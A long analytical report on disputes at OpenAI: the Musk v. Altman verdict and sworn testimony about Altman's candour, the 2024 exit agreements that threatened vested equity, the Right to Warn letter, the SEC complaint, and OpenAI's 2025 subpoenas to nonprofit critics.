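Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable purpose for profit, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant. He asked for tens of billions of dollars, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. OpenAI replied that he was trying to damage a competitor of his company xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's lawyers therefore had a strong reason to challenge Altman's honesty, and they called several of Altman's former colleagues as witnesses or played recordings of them.

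On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* reports that they found his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment barred by the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing. Following the verdict form's instructions, they then skipped all the remaining questions, including whether the defendants had done what Musk alleged, whether Microsoft had helped, and whether Musk's own conduct should count against him.

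The verdict has little to do with Altman's dismissal. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026) reported that the judge set a limit of three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Musk sued on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. Both fall before OpenAI launched ChatGPT and more than a year before the board acted against Altman. The jurors could therefore reach their verdict without deciding whether he or his former directors were telling the truth. Even if Musk had sued in time, the jury would have decided questions about a charitable trust and who profited from it, which would have settled the dispute over Altman's candour only indirectly.

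The jury was also advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict the same day, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk announced an appeal and called the outcome a technicality. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The jury did not decide whether they had. For the candour dispute, the useful part of the trial is the sworn testimony.

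### Candour

Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them, according to The Mendocino Voice. Toner said in a video deposition that the dismissal had no single cause and that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior". McCauley, also on video, said that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman about the four witnesses' testimony, Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. Molo also pointed to Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, in which he said he held no equity in OpenAI but did not mention an indirect interest.

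The four witnesses' sworn accounts overlap, so they are weaker evidence than four separate accounts would be. Murati supplied most of Sutskever's material, and Toner testified that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision to dismiss Altman. If Murati misread an episode, her mistake could appear in all four accounts. Her testimony helps because it put the memo's main source under oath. She has interests too, since she now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab.

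Some of the evidence did not come through her. The directors knew firsthand what Altman had and hadn't told them. There were also notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI years before the crisis. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that memos by Amodei, Sutskever and others added up to what the magazine called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei now runs Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and he had his own fights at OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and that those terms struck Sutskever as unfair.

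There is fairly strong evidence that Altman left directors with incomplete or inaccurate information. People who dealt with him directly have said so under oath, and the published findings of the WilmerHale review don't contradict them. It is harder to establish whether he meant to deceive the directors, and the answer may differ between episodes. The best evidence of his intent would be a comparison of his messages to each director with what he knew at the time.

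### Safety

Toner's charge about safety processes is compatible with WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Directors can object to inaccurate reports about safety checks without believing that any particular product is dangerous. If her charge is true, the board could not tell how well the checks worked, though they may have worked well.

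The most specific example concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. One section of Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about the DSB, the deployment safety board that reviewed models before release. Sutskever never spoke to Kwon, and he admitted under oath that he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had been for or against it. At the trial, Molo contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was needed. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and as Piedmont Exedra noted, an expert like him bases his opinion on facts he assumes the lawyers will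 prove. The DSB's records and Kwon's messages to Murati would be evidence of whether Altman skipped the review, but Schizer's testimony is not.

Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, testified from first-hand experience that OpenAI had turned from research towards commercial products while she worked there, and that in 2024 it dissolved her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI. OpenAI also disbanded the superalignment team, on which Aschenbrenner had worked. Staff could apply for other jobs inside the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work, so she left. Closing two teams is good evidence that OpenAI changed its priorities, but weaker evidence that its models became less safe, because other teams may have taken over some of the work. The closures came after Altman's return, so they can't have been a reason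 for dismissing him.

### Punishing critics

The claim that Altman retaliated against people who criticised him has the least public evidence of the three. Sutskever's memo has a section headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", which includes a screenshot of Murati's review of Altman. The screenshot shows that she had criticised him in writing, but it doesn't show what he did to her in return, and she kept her post as chief technology officer. Another employee, Diane Yoon, had sat in on meetings between Altman and Murati, but Sutskever never asked her about them.

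The other possible case is Toner's own. In October 2023 she published a paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. According to the time-stamped commentary *OpenAI*, she said on the podcast that Altman then began lying to other directors to push her off the board. She was not party to those conversations, so part of her account must be hearsay. Sutskever's testimony gives Altman some support. He too thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and he discussed her departure with Altman and supported it at least at one point. A chief executive may reasonably want a director to leave if she publicly favours a competitor.

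But her accusation was about Altman's method. Chief executives lobby their boards, and he was doing the same if he made his case honestly. But if he invented support among her colleagues, he was deceiving them to remove one of the people who supervised him, which would be serious whatever the merits of her paper. The directors he spoke to could say which he did. In March 2024 he apologised for not handling a dispute with an unnamed former director "with more grace and care", and so admitted only a lack of tact.

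Murati was one of the most senior people in the company, and Toner was a director with a vote on Altman's job, so neither episode resembles the dismissal of an ordinary employee. Aschenbrenner's account is closer, since he said that HR warned him after he took a security memo to the board, but no public evidence ties Altman personally to that warning. OpenAI's exit agreements, which came to light in May 2024, are much better written evidence of how the company treated people it feared might criticise it.

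## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a contract promising never to criticise the company or reveal the contract's terms. OpenAI abandoned most of this within a week of the first press report.

### How the agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which are stakes in a holding company. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets out OpenAI's rules for the units. A quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three years. Anyone who left lost their unvested units, which is normal at start-ups. But leavers had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims". If they didn't, OpenAI would cancel their vested units too and take back anything it had paid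 out on them since they left.

A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, and a new employee who read the clause would probably have expected that. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could decide what else went into it.

The General Release in the exit papers from OpenAI (2024) has 25 paragraphs. The employee gives up claims for wrongful termination, retaliation and whistleblowing, among many others. The employee also agrees not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to any third party in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. This non-disparagement clause has no end date and no exception for true statements, and it protects OpenAI's officers, directors and investors as well as the company.

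A separate clause requires her to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. She is liable if her husband tells a friend. If OpenAI proves that she broke the agreement, it can recover damages, its legal costs and the equity. Disputes go to an arbitrator in San Francisco instead of a judge or jury.

All she receives in return is the right to keep her vested units. Companies often pay departing staff for their silence, usually through severance, but OpenAI was offering people what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Kelsey Piper of Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

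Employees had less than 60 days to sign, because the General Release lapsed if they didn't sign it within seven. Piper found that when one employee asked for another week to review it, an OpenAI representative replied that the company needed a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

OpenAI also controlled share sales. Staff could sell their units only in a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranged or approved. Under the 2023 agreement, the holding company's manager, an OpenAI entity that Altman signed for, decided who could take part. One former employee refused to sign the exit agreement and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his units and told him that he would be ineligible for future sales. He would have kept his units but had no way to turn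 them into money.

The 2023 agreement also let the company buy out a former employee at any time for "Fair Market Value". The company could cancel the units of people it had removed as holders on certain grounds, including a good-faith judgement that keeping them would be "materially adverse" to its interests. Vox described this power to cancel units as applying to anyone the company dismissed, which is somewhat broader than the text.

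### A worked example

Suppose a researcher leaves OpenAI after exactly three years with a grant worth $4 million and savings of $200,000. (These numbers are invented.) Three-quarters of the grant has vested, so she has $3 million in units, and the other $1 million lapses whatever she does. She thinks the company rushed the safety tests on its last model and wants to write an article about it.

If she signs, she keeps the $3 million but can't publish. If she signs and publishes anyway, she risks losing the units and paying damages and both sides' legal bills. If she refuses to sign, she can publish as long as she reveals nothing confidential, but OpenAI may cancel her units. She may doubt a court would allow the cancellation. But even if she puts the chance of losing everything at one in five, her expected loss from refusing is $600,000, or three times her savings, for an article that may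 change nothing. OpenAI could also leave her out of the next sale, which is easier than cancelling her units and doesn't involve a court.

Signing wouldn't make her independent of OpenAI either. In at least two tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current staff could sell $10 million, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2024). Under that limit, she would still have $1 million in units after her first sale, so she would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company until the next tender offer.

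### How the agreements became public

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's governance division in the spring of 2024. OpenAI offered him the exit agreement and he didn't sign, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong that lists former staff. Not signing put his vested equity at risk, but it left him free to talk about the agreement, because the secrecy clause bound only people who signed. Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger weren't bound either, though it's unclear from the post whether they refused to sign or OpenAI never asked them.

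Vox published its first report on 17 May. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024).

On the same day Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team with Sutskever, criticised the company he had just left. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote, in a post that the Office of Senator Warren (2024) later quoted to Altman. He knew first-hand how OpenAI had treated his team's work, but his sentence is an unsworn, general judgement and doesn't identify a test that someone skipped. He joined Anthropic less than two weeks later, which gave him an interest in OpenAI's reputation, although people who think a company neglects safety often move to a rival they think better of. Fortune observed that few of his colleagues spoke up, and quoted a former employee who had signed the exit agreement only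 to avoid losing equity.

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. He added that the provision should never have been in any document, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

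On 22 May Vox published the documents with the executives' signatures. Kwon, as general counsel, and Diane Yoon, the head of HR, had signed the exit letter, under which an employee who wanted to keep vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the General Release. All three signatures on the 2023 company agreement were Altman's. Vox asked how the clauses had got into that agreement without Altman's knowledge, and Kwon apologized but didn't answer the question.

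Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know. They are strong evidence that he approved the rule, but weaker evidence that he read it. The clause is on page 51 of a long contract, and chief executives sign many contracts that their lawyers drafted. It also mentions only a release of claims, so he could have read it and still not known that the release would forbid criticism. But his apology concerned the cancellation of equity, which is in the contract he signed. The evidence against Kwon is stronger, because the threat is in plain words in a short letter, although HR may have added his signature to a standard form. In 2025 a former employee, Todor Markov, stated in a court declaration that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew. Fortune (2025) reported that Markov was one of twelve former employees who asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. Drafts of the 2023 agreement,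 or emails between Altman and the lawyers who wrote it, would be better evidence than either man's word.

### Why documents settled this dispute

The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements took five days to settle because the main question was whether OpenAI had threatened people's equity, and it had made the threat in writing. Anyone could read the letter, and OpenAI didn't dispute that the papers were genuine, so nobody had to decide whether Kokotajlo or Altman was the more honest man. The dispute over Altman's candour depends on private conversations. Four people testified under oath that he had misled them, but outsiders still can't be sure whether he meant to.

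The emails refusing extra time and the letter about share sales existed only because some employees had asked awkward questions instead of signing on the first day. Former employees then gave the documents to Vox, and any who had signed broke the secrecy clause by doing so.

It is much harder to tell how many people the agreements silenced. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that over 500 people may have signed. That figure comes from an incomplete list of former staff that doesn't record who signed, and several people on the list replied that they never had. Because the agreement was secret, the public could easily mistake a signer's silence for satisfaction with OpenAI. This mattered most for former employees who went on to evaluate AI models or advise governments, because some of them might have had to judge OpenAI's safety claims.

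One of them was Beth Barnes of METR, an outside evaluator. She replied that she had signed, but the risk to her equity had never affected her decisions. She had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. In her experience, people held back more because of ordinary confidentiality agreements, a wish to be seen as neutral experts, and the companies' informal power, such as their ability to make life harder for a critic's friends who still worked there. The employee Fortune quoted felt the threat to equity much more strongly, so the agreements probably affected people very differently.

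### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI told Vox it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from them, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage the employee. It began writing to former employees the next day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees, and quoted a message in which OpenAI said it would not cancel vested units, whether or not the recipient had signed the exit papers.

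The messages varied. A man who worked at OpenAI in 2017 commented on the LessWrong post that his email allowed him to criticise the company but not to reveal that he had ever been barred from doing so. He asked HR for permission before posting this. Later employees received a broader assurance that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Barnes was unsure whether such an email was legally binding, since both sides had to sign any change to the original contract.

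OpenAI kept its power over share sales for about a month after the apology. In May a spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". The price may have been the same, but the lower cap on how much former employees could sell mattered more to anyone with a large holding. In June OpenAI said that current and former staff would take part equally in share sales, and it gave up its power to buy people out at will. Earlier sales had penalised people who joined competitors, but Fortune (2024) reported that by December OpenAI had loosened the rules enough that even Anthropic's leaders might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still held.

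### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to companies developing advanced AI. They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account, that broad confidentiality agreements stop them from doing so, and that whistleblower laws are not enough because they focus on illegal activity.

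They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with anyone's vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let staff raise such concerns with the same bodies or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
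4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Thirteen people signed the letter, seven of them by name: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind and previously at Anthropic. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The six anonymous signers were two former OpenAI employees and all four current OpenAI employees who signed, which fits the letter's complaint about fear of retaliation. However, the signers were a tiny share of the companies' staff, and many of their colleagues may have disagreed with them.

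Achiam's objection that staff could already discuss AI's dangers was wrong about former employees who had signed the exit agreement, because they had promised not to disparage OpenAI even on the basis of public facts. His worry about leaks was better founded. The letter's signers accepted that staff who speak publicly should protect trade secrets, avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and first try an adequate internal process if one exists. But the fourth principle has no express exception for trade secrets, and it doesn't specify who decides that a process is inadequate or has failed, so in practice the employee would decide and might be wrong.

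How much this objection matters depends on the secret. An employee who believes her company skipped a safety test can say so without helping a competitor. If she believes a new training method is dangerous, she may have to describe the method, and a foreign government could then copy it. The signers asked for an independent body that could hear her in confidence, which would deal with most such cases. Until it existed, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public, and the objection is strongest against that demand. The principles would not clearly have protected Aschenbrenner, who by his own account shared his document to get feedback on it.

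Other critics found the signers' charges lacking in detail. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail, but outsiders can't tell whether an employee is legally barred from describing a danger or has no particular danger to describe.

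Kokotajlo's one checkable complaint, that GPT-4 was tested in Bing in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board had approved it, was later confirmed. Microsoft reversed its earlier denial, and Senator Elizabeth Warren described the test in a letter to Altman. The test shows that the approval process failed, but not that anyone was hurt. The Right to Warn letter's proposals depend less on such examples than its critics implied, since a company can need a safe reporting channel before anything has gone wrong. Warren's office also made the Right to Warn letter sound more specific than it was, by attributing to it a statement that the signers had lost confidence in OpenAI. The letter doesn't criticise any company by name.

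### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the dispute reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, which has a rule against agreements that impede people from reporting to it. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that a 1 July letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, was written on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers who had filed a formal complaint. A press release from the law firm KKC, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), called the contracts illegal, but this was an advocate's claim and no court or agency had ruled on it.

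The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to give up the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers. They also objected to the secrecy of the agreements.

The 2024 General Release only partly supports the complaint's allegations. It explicitly allows former employees to give information to "any state or federal agency", which is hard to reconcile with the allegations about exceptions and consent. But a later paragraph requires the chief operating officer's written permission to share proprietary information with anyone, and an employee with a week to decide and no lawyer might not realise that the exception took precedence. The release also waives the employee's right to money from claims that an agency brings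 on their behalf. Lawyers could argue over whether that covers an SEC reward, which the agency pays, not the company. The complaint may also be based on other documents, since OpenAI used several versions of its exit papers and had separate employment contracts.

The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements by late 2026. It normally investigates in private and often closes cases without comment, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that the contracts were lawful.

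### The senators' questions

On 22 July, five senators wrote to ask Altman whether OpenAI would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements and remove other terms that could punish critics, such as the power to keep them out of share sales (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). On 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements, the number of times staff had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and a list of any SEC investigations since 2023.

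Kwon answered the five senators on 31 July. He said OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees unless the agreements were mutual, NDTV reported. He also repeated the company's promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research, now described as running "over multiple years", according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). On whistleblowing, he pointed to an anonymous "Integrity Line" that OpenAI had opened in March 2024, two months before the Vox reports, and to a staff handbook that prohibited retaliation.

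Warren and Representative Lori Trahan replied on 8 August with questions about those promises. They asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. They also asked whether the handbook or the signed contract would prevail if the two conflicted. That last answer would matter more than the hotline to a former employee deciding whether to speak, because the exit agreement provided that it superseded almost every earlier understanding between her and the company.

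## OpenAI's subpoenas to outside critics

In 2025, while fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI served subpoenas on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating them. Several said OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate them. The nonprofits had never signed an exit agreement, but some had spoken in confidence with former OpenAI employees.

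Encode and The Midas Project, two of the smallest recipients, have said the most about the subpoenas. Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees, worked on SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. The Midas Project has one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston. It co-published The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on the company's move away from its nonprofit origins, and organised an open letter about the restructuring that drew more than 10,000 signatures. According to Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025), the other recipients included the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

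### How a subpoena to a non-party works

A subpoena is a legal demand for testimony or documents. In an American federal lawsuit, either side's lawyers can issue one without asking a judge, and they can send it to a non-party (someone on neither side of the case). For example, if a builder sues a steel supplier over a cracked beam, the supplier might subpoena the laboratory that tested the steel. The laboratory can't simply ignore the demand, even though nobody is accusing it of anything.

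A non-party that receives a subpoena can hand over the documents, negotiate a shorter list, object in writing, or ask a judge to quash (cancel) the subpoena. If it objects in writing, the lawyers seeking the documents must persuade a judge to order their release. The rules also require lawyers to avoid unduly burdening non-parties. In an unrelated case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Illman (2025) wrote that plaintiffs seeking confidential commercial documents from Microsoft would have to show a substantial need for them, because Microsoft was a non-party.

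In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of a "relentless" campaign against it, including press attacks, harassing legal claims and a sham bid for its assets. A federal judge let the counterclaims proceed that August, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). Proof that Musk was secretly paying nonprofits to attack OpenAI would have helped support the counterclaims.

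### What OpenAI asked for

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI had subpoenaed both Encode and Calvin personally, as Krietzberg reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests for documents, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. Five were about links with Musk or with possible allies of his, such as FLI, Meta and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. One was about Musk's takeover offer of February 2025 and any other bid for OpenAI. In the remaining three, OpenAI asked for much more:

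- all of Encode's funding sources, with the amount and date of each contribution;
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it;
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI.

Calvin said the demand covered his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The legislature was still debating SB 53 at the time.

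OpenAI also asked The Midas Project to identify all its funders and hand over everything it had on OpenAI's governance, but did not ask about SB 53. Field reported that OpenAI asked LASST for communications about two other California bills. One was SB 1047, an AI safety bill the governor had vetoed in 2024, and the other might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

### Kwon's defence

Calvin published his account on 10 October 2025, after the governor signed SB 53, and Kwon replied the same day. Encode had filed an amicus brief, as an outside party, supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk, and he said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was backing Encode. Kwon called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation". Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, had earlier accused the critics of dodging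 the question of "who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

The suspicion had some basis in two facts about Musk, though neither connects him to Encode or The Midas Project. He had given $10 million to FLI in 2015, and he had approached Zuckerberg about financing his bid for OpenAI, according to a court filing described in Rogelberg's *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* (2025). Zuckerberg did not join the bid. Calvin said that Musk didn't fund Encode and that its staff had never spoken to him. Johnston said the same of The Midas Project, and pointed out that its public tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 the year before. Kwon's posts contained no evidence against either denial.

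Kwon suggested that The Midas Project was "suddenly newly formed" after Musk sued. Johnston replied that it was 19 months old, Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. That puts its founding around March 2024, months before the federal lawsuit but within weeks of an earlier suit that Musk filed in state court and later dropped. Kwon was therefore roughly right about the timing, but the timing is very weak evidence of who paid for the group.

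Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, disputed that any of this was routine. He wrote that nonprofits often file amicus briefs and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them for it. Three of the other recipients (LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō) had not filed a brief in the case. Page argued that the common factor among the groups he listed was that they had campaigned against the restructuring. He wasn't neutral, since he had worked with several of them on one of those campaigns, but the court's public docket lists who filed briefs.

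The wording of the requests is better evidence of OpenAI's motive than the choice of recipients, because a company would subpoena critics whether it was looking for ones whom Musk secretly funded or trying to frighten them. Kwon said that asking for "all" documents is standard and that each side's lawyers then negotiate the request down, which is often how lawyers work. But when OpenAI's lawyers asked Encode about the open letter on restructuring, they asked only about Musk's involvement in it. They could have limited the SB 53 request in the same way. Careless drafting might explain the difference, but the SB 53 request as written would have given OpenAI its opponents' correspondence about a bill that it was lobbying to change.

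Kwon also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI wrote to the governor's office, urging California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from the law's main requirements. Whether or not the letter counts as opposition, OpenAI had a use for the SB 53 documents that was unrelated to Musk.

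### What the courts did

No judge appears to have ruled on the nonprofits' subpoenas. Calvin and Mowshowitz both cited a judge's criticism of OpenAI, but it arose from a different part of the case. OpenAI had asked the court to make Meta produce documents about Musk's bid. Meta replied that OpenAI should get them from Musk and xAI, and Musk's lawyers said they had already handed over documents about the bid, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. On 29 August a magistrate judge ruled that further discovery (the gathering of evidence before trial) on the bid and Meta's role would have to wait, according to Koenig, in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (2025). Field quotes a judge who was reconsidering earlier permission for such discovery after "having seen the scope" of OpenAI's efforts. This supports the view that OpenAI's lawyers were asking for too much in the lawsuit generally,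 but it isn't a finding that they mistreated Encode or The Midas Project.

Encode objected in writing and refused to turn over any documents. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon said that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to respond about the rest. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," he wrote. OpenAI could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena, but there is no public sign that it did. This slightly favours the critics, since a company that badly needed the answers would probably have tried. But after the August ruling, OpenAI may have expected to lose. FLI received a subpoena on 2 October, about five weeks after that ruling, so OpenAI had not stopped issuing them.

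OpenAI continued to accuse Musk of orchestrating attacks on it. In April 2026, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The next month, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, but it did not decide who funded the nonprofits.

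### Effects on the nonprofits

Some of the coverage made the delivery of the papers sound more menacing than it was. The headline of Landymore's article describes OpenAI's representatives bringing threats to critics' houses. The man who knocked on Johnston's door in Oklahoma was a process server, someone paid to deliver legal papers. Johnston was in California and received the subpoenas by email. Kwon said deputies often serve papers part-time, and that OpenAI's law firm had told the company someone phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

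A lawyer represented Encode for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. After the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such requests might be appropriate between giant corporations but were "really oppressive" for nonprofits. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

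The risk to sources matters most for whistleblowing. The OpenAI Files drew partly on confidential conversations with former employees. If Johnston had complied in full, OpenAI would have learned who had talked to him and what they had said. An employee who hears about such a subpoena has a reason not to contact a watchdog, whatever OpenAI intended.

Both groups continued to speak publicly. Calvin delayed publishing his account, but said he did so to keep a fight with OpenAI from distracting people from SB 53. Johnston was still criticising the AI industry's lobbying in an interview recorded in June 2026 for the NonZero Newsletter (2026). Any chilling effect is more likely among people who decided not to approach such groups, and there would be no record of those decisions.

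### Achiam's dissent

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded publicly to Calvin's thread in a personal capacity. He said that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but he thought OpenAI could fight Musk with what was already public. He wrote that the company must not do things "that make us into a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He drew this lesson from the exit agreements, which he considered OpenAI's worst crisis so far. He thought Daniel Kokotajlo had been "genuinely heroic" and that the company had corrected that mistake quickly.

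Current employees rarely criticise their company like this under their own names. The four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter all signed anonymously. Achiam had objected to that letter and was not a habitual critic, which makes his judgement more persuasive. But he was reacting to Calvin's thread and claimed no inside knowledge of why OpenAI had sent the subpoenas, so his posts are weak evidence of the company's motives.

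Achiam's worry about his career is also hard to interpret. Kwon wrote that OpenAI's staff were free to express their own views on regulation, yet Achiam, a senior and loyal employee, thought his post was a risk. Mowshowitz, who is usually harsh about OpenAI, didn't hold that worry against the company, because very few employers would welcome such a post. There is no public evidence that OpenAI punished Achiam for it. In February 2026 the company disbanded his team and made him its chief futurist, which could have been a promotion, a sidelining or an ordinary reorganisation.

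### Whether a lawful subpoena can be retaliation

OpenAI didn't employ Encode's or The Midas Project's staff, so the subpoenas were not retaliation in the usual employment-law sense. A company can still use a court procedure to punish someone for speaking, just as it can use its lawful power to dismiss people. But courts are wary of penalising anyone for going to court. In *Bill Johnson's Restaurants v. NLRB* (1983), a restaurant had sued a waitress who had filed a charge with the federal labour board and then picketed the restaurant. The Supreme Court held that the board could not halt a lawsuit that had a reasonable basis, even if the employer had filed it to retaliate. By analogy, OpenAI's questions about Musk would probably be protected whatever its motive, but the SB 53 request would be harder to defend.

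The best evidence of purpose would be how OpenAI chose the recipients and who drafted the requests. If litigators worked from a file of suspected links to Musk, Kwon's account would look much stronger. If the company's lobbyists suggested names or asked for the SB 53 documents, his account would look like a pretext. It also matters whether OpenAI asked recipients about links to Musk before subpoenaing them. Johnston said nobody had ever asked him. The San Francisco Foundation told Field that it had informed OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk, but it still received a subpoena.

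The journalist Timothy Lee raised another possibility, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. In that case its leaders may never have meant to intimidate anyone, although Kwon defended the requests after seeing the reaction. Messages between OpenAI and its lawyers could show which explanation is right, but legal privilege normally keeps them secret.

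## The dismissals of Devin Kim at xAI and Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI

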